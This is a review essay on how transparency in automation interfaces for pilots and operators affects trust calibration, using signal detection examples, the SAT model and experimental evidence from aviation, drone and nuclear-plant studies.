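# Transparency in AI interfaces for pilots and operators: earning trust without causing overtrust

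## What the interface should achieve: reliance that matches ability

Pilots, drone operators and control-room staff often work with software that recommends actions or carries them out by itself. Most of what they know about that software at a given moment comes from its interface, meaning its displays, messages and sounds. Transparency is how much the interface shows of the system's state, goals, reasoning, predictions and limits. Designers add it hoping that people will follow good advice and catch bad advice, but a display can achieve the first without the second.

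When a thunderstorm closes an airliner's destination, the crew must land somewhere else. A diversion planner, a type of program that experimenters have tested with pilots, might rank one airport first. That airport may well be the best choice, but the planner may have used an hour-old weather report, or the long runway there may have closed that morning. The interface should help the pilot accept the recommendation if it is sound and reject it if it isn't. The pilot has to make that judgment in a few minutes while also flying the aircraft.

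### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

The usual name for this kind of arrangement is human-machine teaming. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) describe the American military's version, in which intelligent machines work as the operator's partners and not only as tools, though they judged that the systems of that year were still mostly tools. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) see machines' roles in military command shifting from tools to teammates, and complain that the field still has no agreed definitions for its basic terms. A drawback of the team metaphor for designers is that it makes trust look like something to build up, as with a new colleague.

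*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definitions many later papers borrow, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the airport the planner suggests or leaving the autopilot engaged. In Lee and See's account, which draws on social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. A captain can trust the planner but have no time to open it, and a first officer can doubt its suggestion but accept it because working out an alternative during an engine failure would take more attention than she can spare. A high acceptance rate is therefore direct evidence about reliance but only indirect evidence about trust.

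Lee and See open with accidents in which people trusted automation too much. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. After the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake of rejecting automated controllers, and so lost much of their potential benefit.

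In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures their standard names, misuse (overreliance) and disuse (neglect or underuse). They traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm without considering how rare the event is. For a system that gives advice, misuse means relying on it when it is wrong, and disuse means rejecting its advice when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley also described a third failure, abuse, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. They thought abuse could cause both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to expect too much from a better display when the work is badly divided between the operator and the automation.

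Misuse can arise from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other information, or from complacency, which is slack monitoring of a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to then, ties complacency to multiple-task load, where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. According to Wickens, Clegg and colleagues in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. If the planner recommends an airport with a closed runway and the pilot heads there without checking the airport notices, that is automation bias. If fog rolls in at the chosen airport, the planner gives no warning, and the pilot doesn't check because the planner normally does warn, that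 is complacency. A caution printed beside the recommendation can help only in the first case, because in the second there is no recommendation to print it beside.

### What "calibrated" means

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and undertrust, which they call distrust, falls short of it.

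Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong in each situation. Suppose the planner is right 95% of the time with fresh weather data and 65% of the time with stale data, and that the two situations are equally common. A pilot who always trusts it at 80% is perfectly calibrated on average, but he overtrusts it whenever the data are stale and undertrusts it whenever they are fresh. His trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. They also describe two forms of specificity. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular parts of the system, so a pilot might trust the planner's fuel arithmetic and doubt its weather forecast. Temporal specificity means that trust changes with the system's capability from moment to moment. Resolution and specificity are arguably more useful targets for an interface than calibration,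 because they indicate what information the screen has to show, which in this example is whatever distinguishes fresh data from stale data.

"Transparency" also has an older, nearly opposite meaning in design. In that sense, a tool is transparent when its user stops noticing it, as when a pilot feels the aircraft through a good control stick without thinking about the stick. Here, transparency means being able to see into the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) quotes a similar definition, in which transparency is an interface's ability to let an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The two aims can conflict. A designer could blend the planner into the flight display so smoothly that its recommendation looked like one more instrument reading. The planner would then be transparent in the older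 sense, but the pilot couldn't see that the choice of top airport is an estimate based on assumptions.

### A test for overtrust

Okamura and Yamada turn overtrust into something that a computer can check while a person works. They define three probabilities:

- P_auto is the chance that the system does the task successfully.
- P_trust is the person's estimate of P_auto.
- P_man is the chance that the person succeeds by doing the task manually.

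The obvious definition of overtrust is P_trust > P_auto, but nobody can read P_trust off a person's head. So they bring in a further quantity, the person's own estimate of P_man, which amounts to self-confidence, and they redefine overtrust as two conditions holding together:

P_trust > the person's estimate of P_man, and P_man > P_auto.

A person overtrusts the system when they think it is better at the task than they are, but they are actually better. Undertrust reverses both conditions. The change lets the designer infer the first condition from the person's choice, since someone who hands the task to the system presumably expects it to do better than they would. The designer then has to estimate only the second condition.

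Okamura and Yamada applied this test in an experiment where people used a simulated drone to inspect road images for potholes, choosing automatic or manual inspection at each checkpoint. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the images so that manual inspection would succeed more than 75% of the time on average, which made automatic the better choice only in good weather. The program flagged overtrust when a person chose automatic in bad weather and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints, so that a single slip did not count.

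The test is practical, but it measures something different from Lee and See's concept. A person who believes the drone is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 90% overtrusts it by the original definition. The test does not count this as overtrust, because the drone still beats the person's 75% and handing over is the right choice. If someone knows that the drone is right only 50% of the time in fog, but wrongly thinks they would manage only 40% themselves, the test counts their choice to hand over as overtrust. Their trust in the drone is accurate, but they underestimate their own ability, so a warning that the drone is unreliable would give them no new information. The overloaded first officer from earlier also hands over for a different reason, which is lack of time and not any particular belief about who is better.

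Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, applied the test to pilots. The intended setting is a dogfight in which software flies the aircraft and the pilot, who is also busy with other tasks, can take over at any time. Taylor uses one symbol for both the pilot's ability and the pilot's opinion of that ability, so his version loses the distinction that the second example depends on. In a pothole simulator the experimenter sets P_auto, but in air combat someone has to estimate the chance of winning over the next 30 seconds. Taylor reports that this estimate was hard to compute and useful only if reliable.

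### Two operators with the same score

Over many decisions, we can measure how consistently a person accepts good advice and refuses bad advice. In an invented example, a system gives 100 recommendations, 75 correct and 25 wrong, and two operators each decide which to accept.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 75) | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations refused (of 25) | 8 | 20 |
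| Right decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 17 | 5 |
| Hit rate | 96% | 80% |
| Correct rejection rate | 32% | 80% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.28 | 1.68 |
| Response bias, c | −1.11 | 0 |

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they refuse. Operators A and B both make 80 right decisions in total, but A accepts wrong advice 17 times and B does so 5 times, a difference that matters in a cockpit.

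The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a method for describing how well someone picks out a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how sound it is. Correct recommendations produce impressions scattered in a bell curve around a high value, and wrong ones produce a second, overlapping bell curve around a lower value. The operator accepts everything above some cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and measures how well the operator can tell good advice from bad. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative value means the operator leans towards accepting.

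Sensitivity and bias are calculated from z-scores. The z-score of an acceptance rate is the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies. A accepts 96% of the correct advice (z = 1.75) and 17 of 25, or 68%, of the wrong advice (z = 0.47). Sensitivity is the first z-score minus the second, about 1.28. Bias is the average of the two with its sign reversed, about −1.11. B accepts 80% of the correct advice (z = 0.84) and 20% of the wrong advice (z = −0.84), which gives a sensitivity of 1.68 and a bias of 0. The calculation assumes for convenience that the two curves have the same width, which may not be true for real operators.

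Compared with B, A is somewhat worse at telling good advice from bad and leans heavily towards accepting advice. These problems need different remedies. Information that separates sound recommendations from unsound ones raises d′, but a change of tone, a warning or a reassuring label may only move c.

### When to accept advice

Which operator is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) start from the idea that a rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. They count failing to rely on it in that situation as disuse. For a task with two options, where refusing the advice means taking the other option, a threshold for relying on the aid follows from this idea in three lines.

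Let p be the chance that this piece of advice is right. Accepting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of accepting bad advice). Refusing goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × (cost of refusing good advice). Accepting is the cheaper choice when the first figure is below the second, which rearranges to:

p > cost of accepting bad advice / (cost of accepting bad advice + cost of refusing good advice)

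If accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, a pilot should accept advice that is more than 50% likely to be right. If accepting bad advice is ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%, and a pilot who thinks the recommendation is "probably right" should reject it. If rejecting good advice is ten times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 9%. A crew should obey a warning to pull up from terrain even if it is probably false, because an unnecessary climb wastes a little fuel, while ignoring a real warning can kill everyone on board.

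With the 10-to-1 weighting, each good recommendation refused counts as 1 and each bad one accepted counts as 10. Operator B's mistakes then total 65 and operator A's total 173. Refusing every recommendation, which is equivalent to switching the system off, would total 75. A does much worse than that despite getting 80% of decisions right, and B does only slightly better.

Most of A's excess cost comes from accepting too readily, and A could remove that part without getting any better at spotting errors. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, an operator with A's sensitivity using the best cut-off for these costs would incur a cost of about 60, slightly less than B's actual cost. The best cut-off for B's sensitivity gives about 49. If the costs of the two kinds of mistake were reversed, A would do better than B at their current cut-offs (47 against 155). Whether an acceptance rate is too high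 or too low depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

A diversion usually offers more than two airports, so rejecting the planner's suggestion doesn't tell the pilot which one is right, and the pilot's own ability matters again. If a bad landing site does the same harm whoever chose it, and choosing takes no extra effort, the pilot should accept the advice when the system's chance of being right exceeds their own. Okamura and Yamada's test is based on this comparison. The pilot may also be able to check the advice before deciding, though that takes time. In all these cases, the pilot still needs the screen to provide some basis for judging p in the case at hand, because the planner's overall accuracy of 75% doesn't settle whether it is right about this airport today.

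### Why "more trust" is a poor target

Programme managers tend to ask for trusted systems, understandably, since an aid that nobody uses is wasted money. Konaev and colleagues found that American defence research had put less effort into studying trust directly than into engineering features meant to "build trust into the system". But trust is a flawed target, as the numbers above show.

Suppose a redesign gives the system a friendlier voice and a cleaner layout, and that this moves operator B's bias from 0 to A's −1.11 but leaves B's sensitivity at 1.68. B would now accept about 73 of the 75 correct recommendations, up from 60, and about 15 of the 25 wrong ones, up from 5. Trust scores on a questionnaire would presumably rise, the acceptance rate would rise from 65% to 88%, and the number of right decisions would rise from 80 to about 83. The redesign would look like a success on all three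 measures, even though B would accept three times as many wrong recommendations. If accepting a wrong recommendation counts 10 times as much as rejecting a correct one, the weighted total of errors would rise from 65 to about 153.

Taylor writes that calibrating fighter pilots' trust sometimes means telling them to trust the system less. He calls this counterintuitive, and it probably also makes the feature hard to sell.

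A trusting temperament does not lead to misuse in any simple way either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using. One old result from one condition is weak evidence, but it does count against selecting operators who are suspicious of automation or designing interfaces to make them suspicious.

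### Better automation, harder failures

Improving these systems may not solve the problem of overreliance. Better systems give people fewer wrong recommendations to accept, but evidence from older automation suggests that the more work a system takes over, the worse people tend to cope when it stops working.

An analysis published in 2014 pooled eighteen experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the automation either took over a later stage of the work (from gathering information, through analysing it, to choosing an action and carrying it out) or did more within a stage. The analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and show only whether two things rise together. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved (average correlation 0.51), but performance after a complete breakdown, when people had to do the task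 by hand again, got worse (−0.34). Situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what comes next, also fell (−0.29), though results varied between experiments and in two it rose.

The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments where the step up went from analysing information to selecting the action. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after breakdown. This is probably because people keep the situation in mind when they choose the action themselves. In the diversion case, the step up would be from a screen that lists weather, fuel and runway length for each airport in reach to one that names a single airport.

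This result is tentative. Ranks don't measure the size of an effect. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the −0.90 is based on even fewer. Most of the participants were students, although the experiments with experienced operators did not stand out. A total breakdown also differs from a single bad recommendation, because the pilot at least knows that the planner has stopped working.

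Slides from a NASA talk propose that transparency could remove the trade-off. According to the slides, automation helps, but when it fails, people respond poorly because they have lost situation awareness. The slides add that higher degrees of automation increase both the benefit and the problem, and that transparency can reduce the problem by supporting situation awareness. They put a question mark after the phrase "free lunch", and that doubt seems justified. The pooled experiments showed no sign that better displays of the automated process reduced the trade-off, but there were too few experiments to detect such an effect if it existed.

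### The 2026 criticism of calibrated trust

Since Lee and See, "calibrated trust" has become the standard goal for an interface. Critics have recently challenged both the idea and how researchers measure it.

The terms for calibrated trust are untidy, but measuring it is the bigger problem. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* notes that "calibrated", "warranted" and "appropriate" trust all refer to much the same comparison between believed and actual trustworthiness. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which covers explainable AI (XAI), objects that much of the empirical work still asks people for one overall rating of their trust, which doesn't capture how trustworthy the system actually is. It also notes that studies measure calibration in such different ways that their results are often hard to compare. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in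 explainable AI systems* correctly says that measuring calibration requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. It had no such evidence, so it asked people whether their own trust matched the system's performance. People who overtrust a system normally believe that their trust is deserved, so this question will miss the people a designer most needs to find.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates a user's trust and the system's trustworthiness during a conversation, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports overtrust or undertrust when the difference between the two passes a threshold. Ding and colleagues ran it in hiring, financial and legal scenarios for fifteen sessions and 144 logged steps. They report that the program never observes actual trust or trustworthiness directly. The trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark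 score instead of evidence about the task at hand, and it changed when a human observer annotated an event and judged its severity. Setting stricter thresholds for riskier situations did not make the program's responses sensitive to risk. Ding and colleagues attribute both faults to comparing two single numbers, and they conclude that a future version should use the underlying evidence directly.

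Another problem is that their formula for the user's trust mostly measures reliance. After weighting, about 85% of the estimate comes from whether the user accepted or rejected outputs, and about 15% from what the user reported. Subtracting trustworthiness from this estimate also assumes that 0.7 means the same on both scales, which the way they are constructed does not guarantee.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticize the goal of matching reliance to ability. They point out that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure both in largely the same way, by how often people follow the system. Their main argument is that calibration assumes a correct answer against which to judge the advice, a reference point that stays fixed while the person uses the system, and a settled list of options and aims.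 In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about distance, but distance was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about, so it is unclear whether the hiker's trust was well calibrated. Benk and Sokol distinguish between decisions about which option to take, which strategy to use in deciding (relying on a tool is only one such strategy), and what the goals and alternatives are. Calibration helps people decide whether to delegate to the tool, but it doesn't address whether the tool was answering the right question.

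Benk and Sokol discuss a reply from defenders of calibration, who would formalise reliance better, with stated costs and probabilities, as some researchers have done. Benk and Sokol answer that such formalisms work only once the decision problem is already settled. This is fair, and it applies to the acceptance threshold above, which assumed two options and a known ratio of costs. They propose judging the quality of the decision process instead of the outcome, and admit that this is hard to do. They claim that researchers have used calibration outside the well-defined problems where it makes sense, not that trust is irrelevant.

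For the pilot with a closed destination, the criticism seems to apply to only part of the decision. Some of the planner's results can be checked, such as whether the runway is long enough or how much fuel will remain on landing. Hit rates, d′ and the threshold are meaningful for those items, and a designer can set targets for them. But the ranking of airports depends on how much weight to give a sick passenger's need for a hospital against a stronger crosswind, and two competent captains may weigh these differently without either being wrong. A test that scored every choice other than the planner's first as disuse would count such differences in judgment as errors.

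## Choosing what to tell the pilot or operator

An uncrewed aircraft's planning software could show its operator hundreds of facts, from sensor readings to the routes it rejected, but the operator may have only ten seconds to read them. Researchers have proposed three main schemes for choosing among those facts. The oldest is a short list by Lee and See. A US Air Force researcher published a longer list in 2013, and US Army researchers published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model in 2014. Experimenters have used the SAT model more than the other two.

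### Purpose, process and performance

Lee and See say that a person needs to know an automated system's purpose (what its designers built it to do), process (how it works) and performance (how well it does the job). *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) applies these categories to an uncrewed vehicle whose purpose might be to detect threats along a route. The operator should understand whether the algorithm only monitors an area or also identifies threats within a certain distance (process). The operator should also know that the vehicle tends to be unreliable in a certain terrain but can mark threats accurately with a laser pointer (performance).

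*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) summarises Lee and See's advice to designers, which includes showing the automation's past performance and the intermediate steps of its process, and making the automation simple enough to learn easily. These recommendations can conflict, because a planner with few intermediate steps to show may also plan less well.

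The list works better for a system as a whole than for a single recommendation, because a pilot can't learn from any of its three items whether this afternoon's route depends on an old forecast.

### Information about the machine and about the person

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, divides information according to whom it is about. What he calls robot-to-human transparency covers the machine and its surroundings, in four parts:

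- The intentional model covers why the designers built the robot and the general principles it follows, including whether it may ever override a human order.
- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors. If a rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time, an operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone. An operator who thinks it is on its way back to base will suspect a fault.
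- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. If it combines satellite images with ground sensors, and the operator learns that an enemy has compromised the sensors, the operator can steer by hand.
- The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

Robot-of-human transparency covers what the system has recorded or inferred about the person. It consists of the division of labour (who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the machine currently has) and the person's state, such as overload, frustration or fatigue. The division of labour is easy to display and has an obvious use, because an operator who sees that the system has assigned her a task she isn't doing can correct it. Information about the person's state is more speculative, since software has to infer it from indirect signs.

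Lyons would teach some of this in training rather than on a screen, particularly the intentional and analytical models. That seems sensible for facts that never change. A display is more useful for information that changes from flight to flight.

### The three levels of the SAT model

The SAT model takes its structure from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness. Endsley distinguishes perceiving the relevant things in a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a pilot perceives a line of cloud, understands that it is a storm across the route, and projects that it will reach the ridge before the aircraft does. Chen and colleagues ask what a display must show to give a person a similar awareness of a machine.

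- **Level 1** is the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. One prototype control station for uncrewed vehicles draws a proposed route as a dashed line on the map, which turns solid once the operator confirms it.
- **Level 2** is the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints that the system took into account. If the system picks one of several vehicles for a task, the map can show the vehicles that would arrive soonest as larger icons and the better-equipped ones as more opaque. The operator then sees at a glance that the nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment.
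- **Level 3** is the predicted outcome, with its likelihood and uncertainty. A wide margin around a projected path can indicate that the vehicle may not follow it exactly.

In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat their own levels as separate kinds of information, so a designer can leave one out. They also don't expect transparency to increase trust, since it may reveal that a system is unreliable.

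Adding a level of information to a display has not reliably raised the matching level of awareness. Boyce and colleagues had 45 students monitor a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status, another also saw the hazards and helpful terrain around it, and a third saw predictions and uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly on questions that tested their situation awareness.

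A later experiment with the same kind of robot gave every participant all the displays in turn. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, report that when the display added predictions to status and reasons, participants got better at anticipating what the robot would do, as the model implies. They also got better at explaining why the robot acted as it did, even though the display without predictions also showed its reasons. Perhaps a forecast of how much time and energy each action would use made the robot's priorities obvious. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement.

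The same paper extends SAT to two-way communication. In the original model, information flows from machine to person. In the new version, Dynamic SAT, the person and the machine share their goals, reasoning and predictions with each other, and both keep track of who is doing what, an idea that comes partly from Lyons. Suppose a system shows that it based a plan on three constraints. An operator who knows from an intelligence report that one of them doesn't matter can tell the system to ignore it, and the system can then replan. This works only if the display lists the constraints. The experimental support for the two-way part was thin. The squad robot's display showed how the robot interpreted the soldiers' actions from its sensor data, but Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues left the effect of letting people change the robot's priorities to a future experiment.

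### Where the schemes put limits and failures

The schemes mostly agree that operators should be told what the machine is for, what it is doing and why, but they differ more on what to include about outcomes and about the human.

| What the person wants to know | Lee and See | Lyons | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Purpose | Intentional model | Level 1, as the current goal |
| What is it doing or proposing? | No separate heading | Task model | Level 1 |
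| How did it arrive at this? | Process | Analytical and environment models | Level 2 |
| What will happen if it goes ahead? | No separate heading | No separate heading | Level 3 |
| How reliable is it, and when does it fail? | Performance | Parts of the task and environment models | Mostly Level 3, mixed with predictions |
| What has it recorded about me? | Nothing | Teamwork and human state models | Only in the 2018 extension |

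All three schemes mention the system's limits. Lyons wants a search robot to warn its operator that its sensors detect signs of life less reliably in mountains. Chen and colleagues list limitations and likelihood of error under Level 3, and they point out that an old weather report could make some of a planner's options outdated. But each scheme groups limits with other information under one heading, so a designer could fill every heading without telling the operator when the system fails. For example, "Arrives 14:32, 85% chance of success" is an acceptable Level 3 display. Chen and colleagues place past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3, which suggests that they hadn't quite decided where it belongs.

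Some limits are also harder to display than others. A planner can easily report that its wind data is 50 minutes old, because the data carries a time stamp. But if its designers left icing out of its calculations, it will produce the same confident prediction in icing conditions as in clear air, and the software's own uncertainty estimates won't reveal the omission. The people who built and tested the planner have to write the warning and decide when it should appear.

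A designer can check any proposed item by asking whether it would look different if the advice were wrong. An item that would look the same either way cannot raise d′, the operator's ability to tell good advice from bad. It may still be necessary, as the route is, but adding more items like it could make a recommendation look more thorough without making it easier to judge.

### One proposed route, layer by layer

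Suppose an uncrewed survey aircraft is flying towards a valley when a storm builds on its route. The planner proposes going north of a ridge instead. The operator, who is also working the aircraft's camera, must accept or reject the new route. The table shows an invented display, with reading times estimated at four words a second plus one second to find each symbol on the map.

| Layer | Words or symbols it adds | Question it answers | Reading time |
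|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, plan | Dashed line on the map. "New route: north of the ridge." | What does the planner propose? | 2.5 s |
| Level 2, reasons | Shading for the storm, outline of the closed airspace. "Storm on current route. The south route crosses closed airspace." | Why this route? | 4.5 s |
| Level 3, outcome | Margin around the dashed line. "Arrives 14:32, six minutes late. Lands with 18% fuel (minimum is 15%)." | What happens if I accept? | 4 s |
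| Limits | "Wind data is 50 minutes old. Planner has no data on icing." | When might this be wrong? | 3 s |
| The human | "Your deadline is 14:40. You have the camera." | What has the system recorded about me? | 2 s |

The Level 1 line looks the same whether the route is good or bad. The reasons are more useful if the operator has other information to compare them with. If she has heard on the radio that the airspace to the south reopened at noon, she can tell the planner to drop that restriction and reconsider the southern route. An outdated reason sounds just as convincing as a current one if she has no other information about the airspace.

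The operator can easily compare the predicted outcome with what she needs. The aircraft is predicted to arrive before the deadline and land with 18% of a full tank, 3 percentage points above the minimum. But both predictions depend on the same wind data as the route. If the rest of the flight uses 40% of a full tank in the forecast wind, and a stronger headwind raises consumption by a tenth, the aircraft will burn another 4 points and land with 14%, which is below the minimum. The operator can't see this risk from the outcome line alone, because the 18% looks equally precise with fresh data and with old data. She can read the sentence about the age of the wind data in a second and a half and learn from it which number to doubt.

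The sentence about icing is less well placed. It would be true on every flight, even when ice is unlikely, so operators would probably stop reading it. The designer could cover it in training and show it only when the temperature and cloud make ice likely.

### When there is no time for reasons

Reading the whole display takes 16 seconds by these estimates, not counting time to think. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough for the operator to make a reasonably informed decision. Reading those two items takes 6.5 seconds in the example.

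An operator can compare a predicted outcome directly with a requirement, such as a fuel minimum, without retracing how the planner got there. Reasons often raise further questions, such as which airspace is closed and until when, and are little help if the operator has no time to pursue them. The outcome alone is not enough, however, if it is acceptable only on an assumption that may have changed. In the example, I expect most operators to be better off with the plan, the outcome and the six words about the wind (8 seconds) than with the plan, the outcome and the reasons (11 seconds).

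*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment in which people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy overall, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure. The operator in the route example could not finish reading the full display in 12 seconds. If it showed only the plan, the outcome and the age of the wind data, she would have about 4 seconds left to decide. The reasons could stay one click away for flights when she has more time.

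### Does showing more help on average?

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and the start of 2021 for experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Seventeen met their criteria, about half of them with military settings. Twelve used students or other laypeople as participants. Only four used people with relevant expertise, and in two of those four studies the participants were ordinary car drivers.

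In six of the papers, participants responded to a system's proposals, as the operator does in the route example. Three reported that more transparency helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, and one found no such effect. None found a change in workload. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and stayed the same in another.

One of the six studies used airline pilots, who had to check a diversion planner's recommendations. The pilots checked the plans less when the display was more transparent. This could mean that the display had already given them what they needed, or that it made them complacent. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft and colleagues, 2023) later reported a similar pattern, in which greater transparency reduced checking and decision time but did not make decisions more accurate.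 That is an efficiency gain if accuracy really held steady, but it is not evidence that transparency helps people catch more errors.

In another five papers, participants supervised automation and stepped in when necessary. Van de Merwe and colleagues saw a moderately positive pattern in this group, with better performance, lower workload and situation awareness that improved or stayed the same. Those results come from only three of the five papers. In one of the other two, where people supervised a robot on a course, workload rose, and the experimenters attributed this to the extra text. In the remaining six papers, participants only monitored the automation, and there was no clear pattern.

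Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency is promising for proposals and supervision, without adding to workload. This is a fair reading of the papers, but it rests on counting which experiments found an effect. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and reporting was too uneven for the reviewers to calculate an average effect size. Better situation awareness is also only partial evidence of better performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between the two.

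The review also shows a gap in the evidence for leaving out reasons under time pressure. In all 17 papers, the experimenters increased transparency by adding information to a display without removing any. Comparing these displays can show whether predictions help people who already have the reasons, but not whether people do just as well with only the plan and its predicted outcome.

### Nuclear crews and two kinds of automation

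*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most realistic experiments in the review. Licensed operating crews took part in three experiments in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant.

The first two experiments concerned small, local automation, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks (which block unsafe combinations of actions). Ordinary control-room displays can hide much of what this automation does. The more transparent interfaces showed its activity beside the relevant component and added dedicated displays and spoken messages. Crews using them found the task less complex, responded faster to upsets, detected more process deviations and achieved more of their goals. In the second experiment, crews also rated their own situation awareness higher when the messages gave the cause of an equipment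 failure as well as the failure.

In the third experiment, software carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold while the crew monitored it and intervened when something interrupted it. Extra displays showed the current step, alerts, upcoming actions and what the software had already done. This time the displays did not improve the crews' situation awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals. Crews with the extra displays detected fewer process deviations and verified less of the system's information than crews without them.

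Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to monitor the plant and the software at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the other two in the type of automation, the crew's role and the position of the information, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Skraaning and Jamieson cautiously conclude that designers shouldn't assume the benefits extend to automation that acts like an agent. An AI system that manages a whole flight resembles the third experiment more than the first two.

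### Why the reviews reach different conclusions

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from separate experiments into a weighted average, which gives more information than counting positive results. Two meta-analyses of transparency, both from about 2023, point in different directions. In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) set out to quantify the benefits for use in models of human performance. Later researchers cite their work, along with the review of 17 papers, as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing decisions or adding to workload. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi considered the existing narrative reviews inadequate and pooled the results of ten studies. The pooled result did not justify concluding that transparency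 improves task performance on average in comparable studies.

Failing to establish a benefit doesn't show that there is none, especially with ten studies that may differ a great deal from one another. A hypothetical calculation shows how much those differences matter. Suppose each of ten experiments has two groups of about 22 people, which gives its result a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations of performance. Suppose also that the average benefit across the ten is 0.3 standard deviations.

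If transparency has the same true effect everywhere, the standard error of the average is √(0.3² / 10), or about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.49, so the benefit is clear. If the true effect instead varies between displays and tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error rises to √((0.3² + 0.5²) / 10), or about 0.18, and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.66. The average is still 0.3, but the analyst can no longer rule out zero.

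The true effect probably does vary. "More transparency" has meant shaded hazards on a map in one experiment, spoken messages about failed equipment in another and a robot's predicted use of resources in a third. Even researchers who used the SAT model have disagreed about which information belongs to which level. Small changes in layout may matter too. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) found that transparency improved decisions about vehicle plans without slowing them, but people took longer in a replication that moved the added information to an area below the map.

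The studies also use different measures. One experiment in the review of 17 papers measured situation awareness in two ways. Transparency improved the score when the experimenters asked participants about the situation, but not when participants rated their own awareness. A reviewer could therefore count that experiment as showing either an improvement or no improvement.

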